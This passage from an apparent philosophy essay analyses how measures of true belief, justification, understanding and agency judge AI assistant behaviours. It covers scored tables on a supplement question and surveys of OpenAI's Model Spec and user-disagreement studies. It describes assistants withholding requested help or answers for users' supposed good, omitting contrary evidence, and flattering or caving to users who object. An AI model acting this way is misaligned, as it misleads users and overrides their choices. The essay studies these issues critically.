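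People's reports about their own learning may be no more reliable. In Rani and colleagues' study, 18 of the 67 participants at first doubted that the chatbot had taught them anything but grew more confident in it. One wrote in week 4 that the AI had taught them to check whether several credible outlets carried a story. But at the start of that session, the participants as a group were no better at spotting fakes than they had been a month earlier. This mismatch could be an example of the autonomy self-deception that Bracker and van Woudenberg describe. It could also come from a weakness in the test, because checking other outlets is good advice that people can't follow when they see only a headline and a picture.

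## Which assistant behaviours does each measure approve?

If users can't reliably tell whether an assistant has left them better off, its developers have to choose a measure themselves. The supplement question shows how much depends on that choice. Suppose the supplement does nothing for sleep, and the assistant has the same four options as before.

### Scoring one answer

The table scores each option using invented credences. These rest on the assumptions that a bare verdict leaves the user with some doubt, that hearing about three supporting trials removes part of it, and that hearing about a positive trial brings some of it back, however good the explanation. Guided questions leave the most doubt, because users may answer them wrongly or give up.

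| Option | Credence in the truth | Brier penalty | Justification | Understanding | Agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Verdict only | 0.85 | 0.0225 | Depends on the user's reasons for trusting the assistant | Very little | The assistant judges, and the user knows it |
| (b) Verdict and the three sound trials | 0.90 | 0.0100 | Depends on a selection that looks complete | A little | The user judges from a hidden selection |
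| (c) All four trials and an explanation of the flaw | 0.80 | 0.0400 | Draws on all the evidence | Good | The user can weigh everything or stop reading |
| (d) Questions about the trials, then a verdict | 0.75 | 0.0625 | Draws on all the evidence, if the user finishes | Probably the best | The user weighs everything, by a route the assistant chose |

If only true belief counts, leaving out the flawed trial is the best option and guided questions are the worst. But leaving out the trial is arguably the worst option for justification, because the user mistakes three trials for the whole literature. A user who accepts a bare verdict may at least have checked the assistant's track record.

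Agency is harder to score, because people exercise it both in deciding how to pursue a question and in weighing the reasons for an answer. When a user wants an answer in ten seconds, ten minutes of guided questions have them do more of the weighing but give them less say over how to pursue the question. Whether (d) is better for agency than (a) depends on which of the two matters more. Presenting all four trials does fairly well on both.

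The good scores for (c) assume that users follow the explanation. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* cites research in which people given complex explanations sometimes ignored them, or trusted the system more simply because it had offered one. A user who believes the conclusion because the answer is long has been given good evidence but isn't basing the belief on it.

### Scoring a year of answers

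Suppose the user has 100 questions like this in a year. They ask the assistant about some and judge the rest alone, perhaps after seeing an advertisement. When they judge alone, their credence in the truth is 0.6, which gives a Brier penalty of 0.16 per question. If they learn from the assistant, assume that explanations (c) raise this unaided credence to 0.65 and guided questions (d) to 0.70. The table gives the total Brier penalty for the year.

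| Assumptions | (a) | (b) | (c) | (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks about 80, learns nothing | 5.0 | 4.0 | 6.4 | 8.2 |
| Asks about 80, learns from (c) or (d) | 5.0 | 4.0 | 5.7 | 6.8 |
| Asks about 50, learns from (c) or (d) | 9.1 | 8.5 | 8.1 | 7.6 |
| Asks about 80, learns nothing, and the assistant is wrong about 8 of them | 10.6 | 10.4 | 9.0 | 9.7 |

If a user who learns asks the assistant about 80 of the 100 questions, explanations and guided questions are the two least accurate options, but they are the two most accurate if the user asks about 50. With these numbers, guided questions become the most accurate option once the user judges more than about 43 questions alone. A veritist could then recommend guided questions without valuing understanding for its own sake.

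That result depends on users getting better at judging new claims, but the *Althea* experiment found no such improvement after guided exploration. If users learn nothing and the assistant is always right, omitting flawed trials gives the lowest total no matter how many questions users judge alone.

The last row allows for the assistant being wrong. When it chooses the wrong verdict, let the user's credence in the truth be 0.15 after a bare verdict, 0.10 after a selection of trials that support the verdict, 0.40 after a full presentation and 0.50 after guided questions. Users do better with the last two because they see the studies that the assistant wrongly dismissed. Presenting everything then does better than omission if the assistant is wrong more than about one time in sixteen, even if nobody learns anything. So accuracy alone favours omission only if the assistant is very reliable or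 users would make little use of the extra evidence.

Results on the other measures also change over a year. A bare verdict can become better justified, because the user has time to find out how often the assistant is right. The risk from omission grows with each answer. If the user has a 2 per cent chance of discovering each omission, they have about an 80 per cent chance of discovering at least one in 80 answers, and would then have reason to doubt the other 79.

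Guided questions become less useful for understanding as the year goes on. Working out why a trial needs a comparison group may teach the user a lot in January, but by the twentieth trial with the same flaw there is little left to learn. If each set of questions takes nine minutes longer than a verdict, 80 of them add 12 hours. An assistant designed to improve the user's understanding would ask such questions early in the year and then mostly stop.

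### Seven common behaviours

The same conflicts arise in other assistant behaviours. For each behaviour, the table gives the measure that most clearly favours it and the one that most clearly counts against it.

| Behaviour | In favour | Against | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omitting a misleading source | True belief | Justification | Users avoid a likely mistake, but they take a selection for a fair sample. |
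| Ranking sources | True belief | Agency | Busy users read the best evidence, but by criteria they didn't choose and may not know. |
| Giving a bare verdict | True belief | Understanding | A reliable verdict is quick and accurate, but users can't apply it to a new case. |
| Persuading with true evidence | True belief | Agency | Users move towards the truth, but the assistant has decided where they should end up. |
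| Simplifying with a useful falsehood | Understanding | True belief | A simple model makes a subject clearer, but users who take it literally believe something false. |
| Volunteering counterevidence | Justification | True belief | Users' reasons take account of the objections, but some users lose confidence in a correct answer. |
| Asking questions before answering | Understanding | True belief | Users practise reasoning, but they wait longer and may go wrong on the way. |

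These are the usual verdicts, but the details of a case can change them. For example, counterevidence improves accuracy when the user's belief is false. Omitting a source can make the user's other beliefs less accurate, and a useful falsehood does little harm if the assistant says it is simplifying.

Ranking also need not reduce agency. Koralus (2025), in *The philosophic turn for AI agents*, compares two fridges. Someone who has stocked a fridge with care can eat whatever they grab first, because they would probably choose the same thing after thinking about it. If the fridge contains mostly cake and champagne, they would change their quick choices after a little thought. His example of a bad influence is a food delivery app that shows a hurried customer what is most popular in the area. The customer orders it for fear of missing out, although they don't care about popularity when they have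 time to think.

For a user who wants to know what works, a ranking that puts large controlled trials first is like the well-stocked fridge. They can read the top result and stop, and they would probably endorse that order if someone explained it. A ranking by popularity is more like the app's message. So the objection from agency applies mainly to rankings whose criteria the user would reject or could not discover.

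The row on questions covers only those the assistant asks to get the user to reason. It asks others, such as "Do you take any other medicine?", because it needs the answers to help. Every measure can favour these if they are worth the user's time.

### Withholding an answer so that someone will learn

People who value understanding and agency can have reason to interfere with a user's inquiry, just as veritists can. They often criticise assistants for doing too much of the user's thinking, but an assistant that withholds its verdict to make the user work it out meets all three conditions for epistemic paternalism. It limits how the user can inquire, doesn't consult them about this, and acts to make them epistemically better off. An assistant that hides the flawed trial meets the same conditions for the sake of true belief.

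One could reply that declining to help isn't the same as interfering. A stranger who won't do your homework leaves you free to do it however you like. Koralus discusses a similar dispute about nudges. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who defends nudges, doubts that the distinction between acts and omissions is coherent. Koralus answers that a liberal government needs the distinction, because there are many things it has no right to stop.

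The distinction seems worth keeping for assistants too, but it doesn't excuse this one. The user has asked a question that the assistant normally answers, and the assistant has the answer ready. As with the missing trial, the test is whether the assistant would have answered if it hadn't wanted the user to learn. If so, it is withholding the answer to change how the user inquires. The interference is mild if the user can easily switch to another assistant, and more serious if a school or employer allows only this one.

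The drawbacks of guided questions affect the user straight away. Someone in a pharmacy may have two minutes to decide whether to buy a bottle of pills. If the assistant starts by asking about comparison groups, they may buy the pills before it gives its verdict. In the figures for a year of questions, each set of guided questions lowers the user's accuracy by 0.0525 compared with omission, and learning raises it by 0.07 on each question they later judge alone. They would need to judge about three questions alone for every four guided ones to make up the loss, and an assistant rarely knows whether they will.

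Someone who values understanding for itself could accept a net loss of accuracy. They would still need evidence that the questions improve understanding, just as Ahlstrom-Vij requires veritists to show that an interference is likely to help. The professor who hides the solution to Hilbert's third problem is in a good position to show this, because she knows her student and can see whether he is making progress. He also came to university to learn mathematics, whereas the person in the pharmacy has not signed up to be taught.

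The problem is worse if the measure is epistemic agency, because withholding an answer overrides the user's decision about how to spend their attention. A defender of withholding could say that a small loss of control now will give the user more control later, as when Mary confronts Sarah about her conspiracy beliefs. That is possible, but the later gain is only a prediction about the user's skills, whereas the loss is certain if agency is valuable in itself.

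Guided questions can still be appropriate. Someone who asks for help learning statistics could reasonably complain if the assistant simply gave them every answer. But concern for a person's understanding can lead an assistant to interfere just as much as concern for their accuracy can. Withholding an answer to help someone understand may also attract less suspicion than hiding a study to keep their beliefs accurate, because it looks like teaching rather than censorship.

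### Letting users choose

The obvious remedy is to let users choose between an answer and guidance. A user who picks guidance has agreed to wait, so the assistant is no longer acting without consulting them. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, by researchers at Google, takes roughly this approach. In its example, an assistant working with a user's notes will, if the user wishes, ask what they think of the structure. It doesn't offer to turn the notes into a finished essay.

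Someone still has to decide what happens when the user hasn't chosen. Koralus describes three ways for an employer to offer a pension plan, and an assistant's developers have the same three ways to offer guidance:

- make guidance the default and let users ask for the answer;
- make the answer the default and let users ask for guidance;
- require users to choose before they get either.

Many people keep a default because they never look at the alternative. Suppose that 900 users in 1,000 want answers, 100 want guidance, and 80 per cent of each group never change the setting. If answers are the default, 80 people miss the guidance they wanted. If guidance is the default, 720 people get guidance they didn't want. Guidance would be the better default only if missing wanted guidance harmed a person more than nine times as much as getting unwanted guidance.

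Developers would need to measure these figures. Koralus notes that some researchers find no evidence that nudges work once they correct for journals' preference for positive results. If the same is true of this setting, most users will soon find the option they want, and the default will matter less.

Requiring a choice is less neutral than it seems, because nobody can get an answer without first dealing with a menu. The wording and order of the options could also influence what people pick, as Koralus says of the pension form. Users would probably split differently between "quick answer" and "learn how to judge this yourself" than between "answer" and "quiz".

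Some users will always choose the answer, and developers can't tell why from the choice alone. A busy parent may have decided that they don't need to know how sleep trials work. Another user may want to get better at judging evidence but choose the answer every evening because they are tired. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* describes this conflict between satisfying curiosity now and understanding a subject later. Respecting each choice serves the parent well, but it gives the tired user what they want tonight rather than what they want for the year.

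An assistant could ask users about their longer-term aims and occasionally remind them of those aims. If someone has said they want to learn statistics, it could offer them a question the next time they ask about a trial. Such reminders seem more helpful monthly than daily, when they would become nagging. They also don't help users who can't see that their skills are declining but would want to learn if they knew.

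A compromise is to give the answer and then offer a question about it. The person in the pharmacy gets what they need, and anyone who is curious can continue. People may learn less this way, however. *Althea* cites research suggesting that learners process material more deeply when they have to produce explanations themselves, which is harder once the assistant has supplied one.

Letting users choose between an answer and guidance also leaves open what the answer will include. Someone who chooses "answer" may get a bare verdict, three selected trials or all four, and can't tell from the menu which it will be. The assistant can't easily ask whether to leave out the flawed trial, because the question would reveal that the trial exists. It could ask in advance whether the user wants to hear about weak studies in general. That would be real consultation, but few people could predict how they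 would react to a weak study they hadn't seen.

### What OpenAI asks of its assistants

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave. The October 2025 version ranks possible answers to a question from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer (OpenAI, 2025).

This ranking measures true belief. Goldman's measure and the Brier penalty would both give the same order if users adopt the assistant's confidence and "no answer" leaves them with a credence of one half. The ranking therefore doesn't show which scoring rule to use, or how many hedged right answers would make up for one confident mistake.

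OpenAI also tells its models not to lie by omission, which means deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding of the truth. This probably forbids leaving out the flawed trial, since the user would then believe that every trial had found no effect. But the assistant could argue that mentioning the trial would move the user further from the truth about the supplement. OpenAI needs to specify whether the rule protects the accuracy of the user's beliefs about the evidence or about the question they asked. Companies that build products with the model can override the rule with explicit instructions.

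OpenAI's approach to persuasion is based more on epistemic agency. In one example, a user insists that the earth is flat. The recommended reply states that this contradicts the scientific consensus and adds that the assistant isn't there to persuade the user. A strict veritist would want the assistant to keep presenting evidence, because evidence-based conversations have reduced belief in conspiracy theories, with effects lasting months. OpenAI does allow persuasion on request, so a user who writes "Taxes are bad. Change my mind" should get a counterargument.

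Understanding counts here because the model should assume by default that users' long-term goals include learning, self-improvement and truth-seeking. If the conversation seems to conflict with these goals, the model should briefly point this out and then respect the user's decision. This allows an assistant to offer a lesson on comparison groups, but gives little support to withholding the verdict until the user has taken it.

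In one of OpenAI's examples, a user who is tired of missing promotions asks for a resignation letter and plans to quit the next day. In an earlier conversation, they had said they were saving for a home. In the reply OpenAI approves, the assistant holds off on drafting the letter and suggests other options. OpenAI counts simply writing the letter as a violation. The assistant is withholding help for the user's own good because of something they said earlier. It does so openly, and the user can insist, but the example shows how easily an assumption about someone's long-term goals can become a reason to delay what they asked for.

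The text mostly favours answering without asking questions first. If a user asks about popular colleges in Rochester, the model should assume that they mean the city in New York, say so, and let them correct it. It should ask first only when a wrong guess would have serious consequences or the request is too unclear. This supports asking about other medicines more than it supports asking a series of questions about trial design.

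According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, a later update to the document, in August 2026, clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises, such as a question that assumes the supplement works. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* describes the document as defining how the company wants its models to behave, which is not evidence that they do. Such standards may also not cover every product. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), the corresponding document for Claude, says that some of the company's specialised models don't fully fit it.

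### What researchers propose

*Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* says assistants should support people's reasoning without replacing it. It names agency, autonomy and true, justified beliefs as long-term aims but doesn't rank them. Its most specific requirement, which concerns justification, is that an assistant should be able to explain on request how it reached a conclusion and what would make that conclusion no longer hold. For the supplement, an assistant might say that a large controlled trial with a clear effect would change its verdict. A user who knew this could revise their belief for the right reason if such a trial appeared.

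Koralus makes agency central, and explains in more detail how an outside source can change someone's mind without taking over their judgment. On his account, a judgment is your own if you hold it in a way that responds to further questions. He says people aim for "erotetic equilibrium" ("erotetic" means "about questions"), where their judgments would stay the same whichever relevant questions they considered. Suppose a user believes the supplement works because two friends slept better after taking it. If the assistant asks how the friends would have slept without it and the user becomes less sure, the user has changed their mind by their own standards, even though the question came from the assistant.

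Koralus wants assistants to help users reach stable judgments with as little effort as possible, because people don't have to consider every possible question and couldn't decide anything if they tried. A scientist, for example, can trust an experiment without first ruling out a demon that deceives everyone. Koralus compares such an assistant to a good philosophy tutor, who makes sure that students face the main questions about a topic but doesn't try to win them over. A student may do well in the course and still disagree with the tutor, or never learn what the tutor thinks.

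This fits philosophy better than sleep trials. Two people can hold stable but opposite opinions about whether the supplement works, and one of them must be wrong. A belief may also be stable only because nobody has asked the question that would change it. Koralus would let users draw their questions from the communities of truth-seekers they wish to join, and a community of supplement enthusiasts might never ask about comparison groups. A veritist would want to check whether the stable judgments are true.

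The tutor also steers by choosing the questions. Koralus accepts this, and admits that a manipulator can look very much like a philosopher. He answers that the assistant must itself seek the truth and aim to help the user reach a stable judgment. But the user sees only the questions, not the aim behind them. If the assistant hides its verdict on the supplement while asking questions that lead to it, the user could reasonably feel managed. The assistant could avoid this by stating its verdict whenever the user asks.

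*Epistemic Agency in the Age of Large Language Models* (2026) goes further and denies that a language model's output counts as knowledge, because the model lacks reflective control and commitment to what it asserts. It proposes a "Knowledge-Building Partner", an AI system that supports inquiry without claiming authority. Such a system would present the four trials and leave the conclusion to the user. This protects agency but seems too strict for everyday questions. If an assistant has a long record of correct verdicts, users can have good reason to accept the next one, even if the model lacks reflective control and commitment.

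### How assistants score

Sturgeon and colleagues built a benchmark that scores assistants on six dimensions of support for human agency, including encouraging learning, correcting misinformation and leaving important decisions to the user. According to *Althea*, encouraging learning was among the lowest-scoring dimensions, and even the best model scored less than half the maximum. Scores on this dimension were unrelated to model capability, so there is little reason to expect stronger models to do better on it automatically.

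The assistants also scored fairly low on correcting misinformation. When a false claim appeared alongside the user's question, the typical reply neither repeated it nor pointed out that it was false. This fails the true-belief measure as much as the agency measure, because the false claim goes unchallenged.

A low score for encouraging learning is harder to interpret, because an assistant loses points when it gives an answer to someone who wanted only an answer. *Althea* also cites an analysis of 250,000 conversations with Claude in which the assistant actively taught in two thirds of them. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, because an assistant can explain a great deal without encouraging the user to work anything out. The analysis doesn't show whether users understood more afterwards.

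The benchmark rates only replies, so a high score can show that an assistant behaves like a good teacher, but not that anyone has learned. The guided version of Althea drew on two of the benchmark's dimensions, encouraging learning and leaving decisions to the user, yet people who used it were no better than the control group at judging new claims. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* recommends following users over time as well, and warns that a loss of skill may take years to appear.

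In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) studied how 14 models respond when users disagree with them. The models answered questions about subjects such as health, law and history. After each answer, a simulated user objected without offering evidence, for instance by calling the answer completely false or telling the model it wasn't qualified to give advice. The researchers used another model to classify the 32,340 replies.

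| What happened to the original claim | Share of replies (%) |
|---|---|
| The model kept it | 65 |
| The model softened or modified it | 18.4 |
| The model abandoned it | 15.1 |
| The model replaced it with another | 1.5 |

The models also apologised, praised the user or otherwise sided with them in 85 per cent of replies, often while repeating the same answer. More than half of the replies with an explicit apology still kept the original claim. A user who reads only the tone could easily think they had won the argument.

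An objection without evidence gives a model little reason to change a correct answer. Abandoning the answer makes the user less accurate and gives them no better justification. The rate at which models did this after such objections ranged from 0.8 per cent for GPT-5.2 to 40 per cent for a small DeepSeek model. But the study didn't score whether the original answers were right, so a low rate could reflect well-founded confidence or stubbornness. The classifications are also approximate. The classifying model agreed with a human expert about what happened to the claim in 71 per cent of a sample, and much of the disagreement was about how far a claim had changed.

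When users challenged health advice, the models referred them to an outside authority in 57 per cent of replies, often by recommending a doctor. Across all factual questions, they did so in only about 6 per cent. Sending someone to a doctor may well make their beliefs more accurate, and it is sensible if the doctor can examine them. It does less for their agency than it seems to, because they rely on a different authority without becoming better able to judge the advice themselves.
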